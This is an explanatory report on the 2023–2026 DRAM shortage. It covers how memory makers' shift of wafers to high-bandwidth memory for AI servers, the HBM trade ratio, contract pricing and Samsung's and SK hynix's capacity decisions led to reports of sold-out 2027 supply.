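# Memory makers' shift to HBM and Samsung's sold-out 2027 DRAM supply

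## DRAM, high-bandwidth memory and how both are sold

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron Technology in the United States make most of it. As technology companies built data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), the three memory makers used more of their factory capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a kind of DRAM that sits beside AI processors. Other DRAM became scarce and expensive, and in November 2026 reports described Samsung's DRAM supply for 2027 as effectively sold out. "Sold out" can mean different things depending on how the companies make memory and the contracts they use to sell it.

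### Working memory and its forms

Flash drives and hard disks keep data when the power is off, but they are too slow to feed a processor directly, so a computer copies the data it is using into DRAM. A DRAM chip holds each bit, a single 0 or 1, as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. This is why SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for the company's US share sale, defines DRAM as memory that needs regular refreshing. DRAM loses its contents when the power is off.

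Eight bits make a byte. Chip makers usually count in gigabits and computer buyers in gigabytes, so an 8-gigabit chip holds one gigabyte. Confusing the two throws a price off by a factor of eight. The research firm Counterpoint put the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is $15.20 per gigabyte, or about $243 for the 16 gigabytes in an ordinary laptop. (The average covers every kind of DRAM, HBM included, so a laptop maker's actual bill would differ.)

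Most DRAM in PCs and servers is DDR ("double data rate"), which transfers data twice in each tick of the clock signal, once as the signal rises and once as it falls. DDR5 is the current generation and DDR4 the one before it. Manufacturers solder the chips onto small circuit boards called modules, which plug into the machine. The usual server module, the RDIMM, has an extra chip that relays commands to the memory chips. Phones use LPDDR, a low-power version, and some AI servers now use it too because electricity is a large part of their running costs. "Conventional DRAM" means any DRAM that is not HBM.

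### Inside an HBM stack

According to Fortune (2026), SK hynix and the US chip designer AMD developed the first HBM chip in 2013, and it remained a niche product for years. Its memory cells work like those in any other DRAM, but the maker handles the chips differently after making them.

To build an HBM stack, the maker first opens microscopic holes through the silicon of each chip and fills them with metal, forming vertical electrical connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the chips thin, so that a stack of eight, twelve or sixteen stays under a millimeter tall, and bonds them together. In one method, which SK hynix's prospectus describes, a liquid fills the gaps between the chips and hardens to protect the circuits and carry off heat. The base die, a different kind of chip at the bottom of the stack, links the DRAM above it to the processor. Samsung makes the base die for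 HBM4, the newest generation on sale, in its own contract chip factory, as 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The finished stack goes into the same package as the processor, a few millimeters from it.

All this work increases bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. Bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each one. A standard DDR5 module has 64 connections and, at a common speed of 6.4 gigabits per second each, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections. Samsung's version runs each at 11.7 gigabits per second, according to 박, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for the previous generation, HBM3E. A single stack of Samsung's HBM4 therefore delivers roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second. Most of the gain over DDR5 comes from the number of connections, which is practical only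 because the wiring is short and vertical and the stack sits right beside the processor.

AI processors need this bandwidth because they must read a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory each time they produce a new piece of text. Suppose the parameters fill 36 gigabytes, the capacity of a stack of twelve 24-gigabit chips. One HBM4 stack can deliver them all in about 12 milliseconds. One DDR5 module would need 0.7 seconds, and the processor's arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time. Real servers read from many modules or several stacks at once, but the gap remains wide. According to Fortune, every major AI processor contains HBM.

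AI servers use conventional DRAM as well as HBM. Their AI processors use HBM, while the ordinary central processors (CPUs) that prepare data and coordinate the work use conventional DRAM, according to Counterpoint research reported by GamesBeat. Cloud operators are moving from four AI processors per CPU to two, according to Counterpoint figures published by 凤凰网, and the ratio is still falling because AI agents that carry out long tasks put more work on the CPU. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

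In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue was almost double its level of a year earlier, but HBM's share of all DRAM revenue fell because DDR revenue had risen by 500% and LPDDR revenue by nearly 400%. Higher prices account for much of that rise. Still, AI data centers leave less conventional memory for other buyers, because their demand for HBM takes up factory capacity and they also buy conventional DRAM themselves.

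### Wafers and bits

Both kinds of memory begin as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory prints hundreds of chips or more at a time. Wafer capacity is the number of wafers that a factory can process in a month. Bit supply is the total storage capacity of the memory that comes out. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

bit supply = wafers × working chips per wafer × bits per chip

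An imaginary factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month and gets 1,000 working 16-gigabit chips from each would have a bit supply of 200 million gigabytes a month. If it moved to a finer manufacturing process that fits 20% more chips on a wafer, its bit supply would rise to 240 million gigabytes from the same number of wafers. For decades the industry got much of its growth this way. If the factory instead used some of its wafers for HBM, its wafer capacity would stay the same but its bit supply would fall, because a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM.

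Micron's management told investors in June 2026 that each move to a finer process was bringing slower growth in bits, so makers needed more wafers and more cleanroom space, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. A new process also tends to start with a lower yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Capacity figures therefore do not directly measure supply, and revenue is an even worse guide. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 makers directed most of their added capacity to server memory and total bit shipments grew only modestly, while industry revenue rose 59.5% from the previous quarter. In the third quarter, bit shipments rose about 4%, according to Counterpoint. Revenue reached nearly $200 billion, almost five times the figure a year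 earlier. At $1.90 per gigabit, that revenue corresponds to about 13 billion gigabytes of memory.

### Moving capacity between products

Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, point out that the production lines that make HBM also make standard DRAM. A maker can therefore shift wafers between the two as prices and orders change. In 2026, for example, SK hynix had trouble with the timing of data signals in its HBM4, which delayed a customer's approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. TrendForce's analysts concluded that SK hynix had meanwhile switched part of the capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

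Switching production between conventional DRAM and HBM takes time and money. A wafer spends months in the factory, and the chips for an HBM stack have their own design, so a decision to switch affects only wafers that have not been started. HBM also needs extra tools to make the vertical connections, thin the chips, and stack and test them. SK hynix is building a separate plant for advanced packaging in Cheongju, South Korea, and expects to finish it at the end of 2027. The customer then has to approve the product, often after long and strict testing. Fewer of these obstacles apply to a maker that wants to produce less HBM, so moving capacity out of HBM is probably easier than moving it in.

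### The three makers

Samsung is the largest seller of DRAM overall. SK hynix built a long lead in HBM by continuing to invest while it was a niche product, and Samsung has been closing the gap. The latest DRAM revenue shares are TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The latest full set of HBM revenue shares is a quarter older and comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

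| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | 20.6% | 18% |

Together the three took 87% of DRAM revenue. China's CXMT came fourth with 9% by Counterpoint's count, up from 5% a year earlier. Most of what remains belongs to small Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond, which make older types of memory that the big three are leaving behind. In HBM, Counterpoint lists nobody but the big three. (Its HBM shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

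For the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix's prospectus cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that puts the company's HBM share at 56.4%, while Counterpoint puts it at 58%. A difference of a point or two between firms means little, but HBM shares have shifted by far more than that since the second quarter of 2025, when SK hynix had 64% of the market and Samsung 15%.

Samsung may since have taken the lead, but the evidence conflicts. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. It derived these figures indirectly, from export statistics for the Korean regions where each company produces or packages its HBM. On its October 29 earnings call, Samsung said that its share of the HBM market appeared to have caught up with its share of the DRAM market, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사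 추가 공급 요청 지속*. That would put Samsung at about 38%, and if Micron stayed near 18%, SK hynix would still be ahead with about 44%.

### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Large buyers, such as computer and phone manufacturers and cloud data center operators, negotiate contract prices directly with memory makers. A contract price usually holds for a month or a quarter, and the talks can run well into that period. On October 29, 2025, four weeks into the fourth quarter, buyers and makers of server memory were still negotiating that quarter's price (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). TrendForce had just raised its forecast for the quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, and thought a further revision was likely.

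A manufacturer that buys this way does not know what its memory will cost two quarters ahead. This suits it well enough when memory is plentiful, because prices often fall. In a shortage, it cannot be sure of the quantity either, because a memory maker that cannot fill every order gives each customer only part of what it asked for, called its allocation.

The spot price is the price of chips that traders sell for immediate delivery. News reports often cite it because it changes daily and anyone can look it up, but only a small part of the world's DRAM is sold this way. A jump in the spot price is a sign that some buyers are currently short of chips, but readers can't tell from it what a large computer maker is paying.

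A long-term agreement (LTA) sets the volumes that a maker will deliver over several years and the method for setting the price. Sometimes the customer pays part of the price in advance. Micron's five-year contracts, for example, include minimum and maximum prices and cash deposits, according to Fortune (2026). Large buyers are signing more of these agreements and relying less on the spot market as a result, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that the agreements could soften the industry's usual swings between glut and shortage. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter of 2026, partly because price ceilings in LTAs cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy.

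Customers with long-term agreements (LTAs) also continue to buy quarterly. After North American cloud companies had closed their multi-year deals, they ordered additional server modules, and Evertiq reports that these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. An LTA gives its holder a first claim on a maker's output, but the holder can still compete for the rest. Agreeing on a volume does not always fix the price. Under a contract with a floor and a ceiling, a maker can commit a whole year's production before it knows how much it will earn.

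## 2023 to 2025: makers give more wafers to HBM

In 2023 memory makers could not sell all the DRAM they could produce. The memory business has long gone through booms and busts. Fortune reports that high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest, the extra supply brings prices down, and manufacturers cut back until prices rise again. In the 2023 bust, Micron's DRAM revenue fell 51% to $11 billion for the financial year that ended around the start of September, and the company made an operating loss of $4.8 billion, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023).

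### Capacity lost in the slump

Micron responded by starting fewer wafers for both DRAM and flash storage. By mid-2023 it had cut the number by nearly 30% from the 2022 peak. This left machines idle, and Micron moved some of them from older production lines to its newest manufacturing processes. A newer process fits more bits on each wafer but takes more steps, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. For example, machines that can carry out a million steps a month can finish 1,000 wafers that need 1,000 steps each, but only 833 that need 1,200.

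Part of the cut therefore became permanent. In March 2024 Micron was fully using its main production lines again, but it expected to end that financial year with at least 10% less wafer capacity than at the 2022 peak, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). Micron described the loss as industrywide, which may well be right, but its remarks are better evidence about its own factories than about those of Samsung and SK hynix.

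Investment also stayed low. Micron was short of money and planned to spend less on wafer-processing equipment in its 2024 financial year than in 2023, which had already been a year of cuts. HBM was one of the few things it was still willing to expand, and it planned to double its spending on assembly and testing over the same period, mainly to produce HBM3E.

### Orders for HBM rise

AI servers sold well during the slump. Data center operators had moved money to them from ordinary servers, and total server shipments fell by more than 10% in 2023, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Memory makers had few other profitable uses for the wafers they moved to HBM at that point.

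Micron started volume production of HBM3E in the winter of 2023–24. By March 20, 2024, it had sold its entire 2024 HBM supply and allocated most of its 2025 supply. Its HBM revenue grew from about $325 million in the quarter ending around the start of September 2024 to nearly $2 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, an investors' forum post that collects the company's figures.

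Micron's forecasts for the whole HBM market grew just as quickly. In December 2024 it estimated that year's market at $16 billion and expected the market to pass $100 billion by 2030, according to MarketBeat's transcript of the call (2024). A year later, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) estimated the 2025 market at $35 billion and forecast about $100 billion in 2028, two years sooner than before.

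New factories could not supply this growth in time. In AllMind's transcript *Micron Technology Inc Post Earnings Analyst Call*, C.J. Muse of the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald noted that Micron's new factories would not be ready until its 2027 financial year at the earliest, and asked whether the HBM planned for 2025 would therefore come entirely from converting DDR5 production. A converted wafer yields less memory as HBM than it would as DDR5.

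### Why HBM needs about three times the wafer capacity

HBM uses about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as conventional DRAM. Memory makers call this multiple the trade ratio, and it is the product of several factors.

The biggest reason HBM takes more wafers than DDR5 for the same amount of memory is that its chips are larger. According to Micron, an HBM3E chip is roughly twice as big as a DDR5 chip that stores the same amount. The memory cells are much the same, but the HBM chip also needs room for the vertical connections that pass through it and the circuits that drive them. At twice the size, half as many chips fit on a wafer, so this difference alone doubles the number of wafers needed. Larger chips also lose more silicon to defects, because a speck of dust that ruins a chip wastes twice as much silicon when the chip is twice as large.

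More memory is lost after the wafer is finished. A failure in one layer during thinning, stacking or bonding can spoil the whole stack. Suppose that each chip comes through thinning and bonding 98% of the time and that any failure ruins the stack. A stack of eight chips would then work 85% of the time, a stack of twelve 78% and a stack of sixteen 72%. (These rates are only an illustration. Makers keep their real yields secret.)

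Each stack also needs a base die, which uses silicon but stores no customer data. How much base dies add to the shortage of DRAM wafers depends on where they are made. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, while Samsung makes them in its contract chip factory, where they don't take wafers from DRAM production.

For the ratio to rise from two to three, a maker has to lose a further third of its output to defects, stacking failures and the base die combined. In a stack of twelve chips, stacking failures alone would cause that loss if each chip were stacked successfully about 96.7% of the time. That rate is plausible for a difficult new product, but Micron lists the causes without saying how much each contributes.

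### Where the figure comes from

The figure of three traces back to Micron. In September 2023 the company gave only the difference in chip size. On December 20, 2023 it put the overall ratio at "more than two", and on March 20, 2024 it said that HBM3E used approximately three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. By March it was producing HBM3E in volume and had actual yield data, which may be why it could be more exact. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts on the March call that a factor of three was common across the industry, according to Insider Monkey.

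Later articles often repeat the number without its source, so the repetition is not independent confirmation. Micron also has some interest in stressing how hard memory is to supply. Still, the doubled chip size and the stacking losses are ordinary engineering effects that make a ratio well above two hard to avoid.

Micron's March 2024 figure compares HBM3E and DDR5 made with the same manufacturing process, but the processes can differ. Micron designed its HBM3E for a process called 1-beta, while a newer one, 1-gamma, was due to produce most of the company's DRAM bits by the second half of 2026. A wafer of 1-gamma DDR5 holds more memory than a wafer of 1-beta DDR5. If a maker gives up DDR5 wafers on the newer process to make HBM on the older one, it loses more than three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM.

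The ratio is also rising with each generation of HBM. In March 2024, Micron predicted a higher ratio for HBM4 than for HBM3E because HBM4 would perform better and need more complex packaging. In June 2025, it expected the HBM4 ratio to be above three and moving towards four, according to *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a third-party summary of that month's earnings call. In May 2026, Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, still put the ratio at "more than three" and said it was increasing with successive generations, as Otto (2026) reports in *Micron*. Four is a reasonable guess for the future ratio, but Micron has not given it as a measured result.

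### What happens when a maker moves 20 wafers

A hypothetical maker processes 100 wafers, each of which yields 3 units of conventional DRAM, for a total of 300 units. It then moves 20 wafers to HBM, and each of those yields 1 unit.

| | Conventional wafers | HBM wafers | Conventional units | HBM units | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| After, trade ratio of 3 | 80 | 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 |
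| After, trade ratio of 4 | 80 | 20 | 240 | 15 | 255 |

Conventional supply falls from 300 to 240, or 20%. HBM adds 20 units, so total bits fall by 13%.

Moving 20% of the wafers to HBM removes 20% of conventional supply, whatever the trade ratio is. The maker in the example gives up 60 of its original 300 units of conventional memory to get 20 units of HBM. Some coverage has misread the ratio and tripled the effect. In *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, Rojas (2026) wrote in November that capacity redirected to AI memory "removes roughly three times that amount" from the supply for PCs, phones and game consoles. If that were so, moving 20% of the wafers would remove 60% of conventional supply, and moving a third would remove all of it. The mistake probably comes from confusing wafers with bits.

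The ratio matters when a maker has promised a customer a certain amount of HBM. To deliver 20 units of HBM at a ratio of three, the maker needs 20 wafers. At a ratio of four, it needs almost 27, and its conventional output falls 27% to 220 units. So if HBM4 has a higher ratio than HBM3E, supplying the same number of gigabytes leaves fewer wafers for conventional DRAM.

Conventional output can still grow while HBM takes a larger share of the wafers. Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* gives industry projections that wafer supply will grow by about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028, with about half of the increase going to HBM. If the maker in the example, with 80 conventional wafers and 20 for HBM, expands at this rate, after a year it will have 86 conventional wafers and 26 for HBM. The conventional share falls from 80% to 77%, but the number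 of conventional wafers rises by 7.5%. If a finer process also fits 7% more bits on each wafer, conventional output rises from 240 units to about 276, or 15%, which matches the projected growth for non-HBM DRAM.

Buyers can still face a shortage, because demand grows by 22% a year in the same projections. If supply and demand both started at 240 units, buyers would want 293 units after a year and be 17 short. After two years they would be about 40 short, even though the maker would be producing nearly a third more conventional memory than at the start.

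### The end of DDR4

DDR4 became scarce partly for a separate reason: makers were retiring it. Micron expected to sell more DDR5 than DDR4 from early 2024, and it was already moving equipment from older production lines to newer processes. According to the summary of Micron's June 2025 call, DDR4 and LPDDR4, the equivalent for phones, were in short supply because makers were ending production. A planned retirement tends to cause a shortage by itself, because customers who cannot redesign their products in time place large final orders just as the maker is producing less.

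Prices fit this timing. According to Rojas, the average price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose in October 2026 for the 19th month in a row, so the run began in April 2025, several months before server makers' demand rose sharply. Rojas attributes the price rise to HBM, but HBM cannot be the only cause, because the makers had already planned to stop producing DDR4, an older product.

Manufacturers of cars and industrial equipment have been among the most exposed because they often sell the same design for many years, and a board built for DDR4 cannot take DDR5. Micron has kept some supply for them. In June 2025 it announced plans to expand and modernize its factory in Manassas, Virginia, which serves automotive, aerospace, defense and industrial customers (Micron, *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). By December, car and industrial customers had strong demand for DDR4 and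 LPDDR4X, a later version of LPDDR4, and Micron was investing in Manassas to supply them for the long term.

### Late 2025: servers, commitments and "sold out"

The general shortage began in the second half of 2025, when customers started to order many more servers. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) on September 23, Micron raised its forecast for 2025 growth in the number of servers sold worldwide from around 5% to about 10%, and said the outlook for traditional servers had strengthened significantly. By December 17 its forecast was in the high teens. Makers had been moving wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM, and buyers now wanted much more conventional DRAM for these servers.

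Micron's results for September to November 2025 show the effect. Its DRAM prices rose by about 20% from the previous quarter, while the number of bits it shipped rose only slightly. The division that serves phone and PC makers shipped fewer bits, but revenue at the core data center division rose by 51%, partly because it shipped more. Some of the memory that phone and PC makers did not get may therefore have gone into ordinary servers rather than HBM.

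Makers also began to describe their 2026 production as sold, though their claims differed in scope. According to Rojas, SK hynix said on its October earnings call that its capacity for HBM, DRAM and flash was "essentially sold out" for 2026. Rojas does not give the year of the call, but it must have been 2025, because little of 2026 would have been left to sell by that October. The statement went further than earlier ones about HBM because it also covered conventional memory. Rojas adds that much of the capacity was committed to Nvidia's AI processors, but does not say how much of the rest was under binding contracts or at what price.

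Micron made a narrower and more precise statement on December 17, 2025, when it said it had agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026, including HBM4. For conventional DRAM, it was still discussing multiyear contracts with "specific commitments", and it said it could not meet demand in any part of the market. Customers had paid to reserve memory before, though on a small scale by later standards. In the quarter to November 2023, with the slump barely over, Micron received $600 million in advance from customers who wanted to secure its newest products.

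On December 3, 2025, two weeks before that call, Micron (2025) announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. Its Crucial brand had sold memory modules and storage drives for 29 years to people who build or upgrade their own computers. Micron said it would ship Crucial products only until the end of February 2026 but would continue to honor warranties. Sumit Sadana, the company's chief business officer, said the aim was to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

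The closure did not reduce the world's supply of DRAM, because Micron could use the same chips for other customers, and it continued to sell memory to PC makers. But people who bought modules in shops lost one of their main suppliers. Micron's own explanation of the decision is unusually clear evidence of how a maker ranks its customers in a shortage.

### How much of the shortage HBM explains

A rough estimate is possible from the amount of HBM produced. Digital Citizen reports that Samsung is projected to ship 12 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026 and SK hynix 18 billion. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that the industry ships about 53 billion gigabytes of DRAM of all kinds in a year. The projected 30 billion gigabytes of HBM would be more than half of that, which cannot be right, so the unit must be wrong. If the projections are in gigabits, the two companies would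 ship 3.75 billion gigabytes. Adding Micron in proportion to its 18% share of HBM revenue brings the total to about 4.6 billion gigabytes.

HBM would then be about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026. At a trade ratio of three it would use about 22% of the wafers, close to the share in the worked example. Makers could have used those wafers for nearly 14 billion gigabytes of conventional memory, which would have raised conventional supply by a little under 30%. (The estimate ignores differences between manufacturing processes, and Micron's share of bits may differ from its share of revenue.)

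Demand has been growing fast enough to absorb that much memory. Micron estimated in December 2025 that demand for DRAM bits had grown by slightly more than 20% that year. At that pace, less than a year and a half of growth would equal all the conventional memory that the industry gives up to make HBM. Without the shift to HBM, the shortage would probably have come later and been milder, but two or three years of such growth could still have caused it.

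The order of events also suggests that the shift to HBM was not enough by itself to cause the large price rises. Makers had been moving wafers to HBM since 2023, yet in June 2025 Micron's customers still had generally healthy stocks of memory. Supply of Micron's newest products was tight by then, but the large price rises came only after the server forecasts went up. PCs and phones also added to demand. PC sales grew faster than Micron had expected, partly because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. Of the flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025, 59% had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, more than twice the proportion a year earlier.

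But much of the new demand for conventional memory also came from AI. Memory forecasts rose sharply in late 2025, which Micron attributed to its customers' plans for AI data centers.

Low investment after 2023 made the shortage worse. In earlier booms, a maker with rising orders could often fit more machines into space it already had. But in June 2026 Mark Murphy, Micron's finance chief, told analysts that extra wafer capacity would need new factories, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. The slump probably mattered most because it delayed their construction. Factories take years to build, so any that could help in 2026 had to be started in 2023 or 2024, when Micron was holding back spending because memory prices were too low to justify it.

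By December 2025 Micron had raised its planned capital spending for the financial year to about $20 billion, compared with the $7.5–8 billion it had planned for 2024. Its first new factory in Idaho was not due to produce wafers until mid-2027. Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026, and said they would grow faster if makers could produce more.

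## January to June 2026: ordinary memory becomes as profitable as HBM

In early January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 55–60% in the first quarter from the quarter before (*Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*, 2026). US cloud companies were locking in supply, and other buyers had to accept higher prices to get any. Four weeks later, TrendForce raised its forecast to 90–95% (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026). Prices rose 93–98%, slightly more than the revised forecast, and DRAM industry revenue rose 81% to $97 billion (*Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ*, 2026).

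In February TrendForce expected the price of PC memory to more than double in a single quarter, compared with rises of around 90% for server and phone memory. PC makers had sold more machines than expected at the end of 2025, and even the largest, which had allocations from the memory makers, were running down their stocks of memory. Makers of flash storage were switching some of their production lines to DRAM because it was more profitable.

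TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58–63% for the second quarter. After rises of 95% and then about 60%, memory that cost $100 in late 2025 would have cost about $310 by the middle of 2026. The price of DDR4, which makers were retiring, had risen even more. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs cost $2.10 at the end of May 2025 and $20 a year later, according to Kim's *General-Purpose DRAM Surpasses HBM Margin Rates* (2026). In early July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a much smaller rise of 13–18% for the third quarter, because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

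### Samsung's April earnings call

On April 30 Samsung said that customers had booked all the HBM it could make in 2026 and that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027, Seok reported for the Korean news site Digital Today. Customers who feared a shortage were ordering early for 2027, which they had not done in past years. Samsung was meeting a smaller share of demand than ever. Kim Jaejune, head of its memory business, expected "significant shortages" across memory products through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*.

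"Fully booked" referred to HBM for 2026. Samsung did not say it had sold its 2027 HBM. An early order is a weaker commitment than a contract with an agreed price, and talks over 2027 HBM prices were still going on in August.

Samsung also acknowledged that conventional DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. HBM prices are agreed once a year, in advance, because makers need time to prepare the equipment for stacking and packaging. When memory prices rose quickly, quarterly contract prices for conventional DRAM rose within months, while HBM stayed at prices set in 2025. Samsung expected the gap to narrow sharply in 2027, but it was about to negotiate that year's HBM prices and had an interest in telling customers to expect increases.

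### What a wafer earns

A maker that can use a wafer for either product can compare what the wafer would earn. Suppose that a wafer yields 3,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM, a trade ratio of three. If conventional DRAM sells for $4 a gigabyte, the wafer brings in $12,000, and HBM has to sell for more than $12 a gigabyte to do better. In general, leaving aside the extra cost of packaging, HBM earns more per wafer only if:

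HBM price per gigabyte > trade ratio × conventional price per gigabyte

In *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), TrendForce expected HBM to use 22% of DRAM wafers and supply 9% of DRAM bits in 2026. On those estimates, HBM would use about 2.9 times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM. Extra packaging costs further raise the price at which HBM is as profitable as ordinary DRAM.

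In June 2026 a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $1,200 to $1,300, according to industry estimates that Kim reported. That is about $19.50 per gigabyte. But such a module typically contains 80 gigabytes of DRAM, including extra chips for correcting errors, so the price per gigabyte of chips was about $15.60. The research firm SigmaIntel put the average 16-gigabit chip at $28.50 in the second quarter, up from $19.20 in the first, according to Wccftech's *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment*. The second-quarter price works out to a similar $14.25 per gigabyte. At a trade ratio of three, HBM would have needed to sell for roughly $43 to $47 per gigabyte.

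SK hynix's 2026 price to Nvidia for an HBM4 stack was in the mid-$500s, according to industry sources cited by DIGITIMES. A stack holds 36 gigabytes, so this is about $15 per gigabyte. Samsung was reportedly asking about $700 a stack in February, or $19 per gigabyte (Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips*). By mid-2026, an HBM4 wafer at SK hynix's price earned about a third as much as a DDR5 wafer.

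The comparison is rough because the HBM prices come from unnamed sources, large customers may pay less than the published price for DDR5, and the trade ratio differs between products and factories. Still, these errors are too small to close the gap. Even at a trade ratio of two, which accounts only for HBM's larger chips and assumes no stacking failures, HBM would have needed to sell for $28 to $31 per gigabyte to match DDR5.

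The date of the crossover is less certain. TrendForce estimated from chip sizes, yields and prices that the 64-gigabyte server module overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026. But if server module prices rose about as fast as those of conventional DRAM in general, the June price implies that the same module cost around $400 in late 2025. That is $5 per gigabyte of chips, so HBM would already have had to sell for $15 per gigabyte to match the module's revenue per wafer. The main HBM product at the time, a twelve-layer HBM3E stack, cost in the mid-$300s, or about $10 per gigabyte. The simple formula puts the crossover at least a quarter earlier than TrendForce did, perhaps because TrendForce assumed better HBM yields.

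Estimated profit margins, the share of revenue left after costs, are also higher for conventional DRAM. The Korean outlet Bloter put HBM's margin about 40 percentage points below DDR5's in August, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). The difference in profit per wafer can be much larger than the margins suggest. In a hypothetical case, a DDR5 wafer costs $10,000 to process and package, and an HBM wafer costs $15,000. At a 90% margin, the DDR5 wafer sells for $100,000 and earns $90,000. At a 50% margin, the HBM wafer sells for $30,000 and earns $15,000, one-sixth as much.

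### SK hynix slows its conversion to HBM4

On June 23 the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that SK hynix was delaying the conversion of some HBM3E production lines to HBM4 and planned to sell more conventional DRAM. Awesome Capital's *Korean Article That Sent Memory Stocks Tumbling And Sparked A Global Selloff* (2026) reproduces the article in English. An unnamed official familiar with SK hynix told Chosun Biz that the company changed its plans because its managers saw Samsung making large profits from conventional DRAM and because production forecasts were falling for Rubin, the Nvidia processor that uses HBM4. South Korean shares fell about 10% that day, and the exchange halted trading.

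TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) for the same day gave a more technical explanation, that SK hynix had redirected capacity because of the data-timing trouble that delayed its HBM4. In April, TrendForce had also relayed a report that SK hynix would ship 20–30% less HBM4 than planned because of delays to Rubin.

These explanations can all be true. If a customer can't yet use or approve a maker's HBM4, the maker has good reason to use the wafers for DDR5 instead, especially when DDR5 earns more. But the explanations differ on how long the change should last. A change caused by a timing fault should end when engineers fix the fault, while one driven by profit should last as long as the price gap.

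SK hynix confirmed only part of this. On its July 29 earnings call, it said shipments of some high-value products had slipped from the second quarter into the second half of the year, according to *SK하이닉스 "고부가 제품 출하 하반기로 밀려…HBM4 판매 확대 기대* (권, 2026). It expected to increase both HBM4 and DRAM made with its newest process, 1c. It also said it planned production around customers' needs and the supply of each product rather than short-term price changes or a single quarter's profit. That is close to denying the motive Chosun Biz described, but a company would be unlikely to tell its HBM customers that it was making less for them because others paid more.

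The amount of memory involved was small. TrendForce cut its forecast for SK hynix's 2026 HBM4 shipments from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion (*Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy*, 2026), a difference of about 63 million gigabytes. At a trade ratio of three, the same wafers could make about 190 million gigabytes of conventional DRAM, or 0.4% of the roughly 53 billion gigabytes of memory the industry ships in a year. TrendForce also raised its forecast for Samsung from 3.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion, so the two companies' combined forecast did not change.

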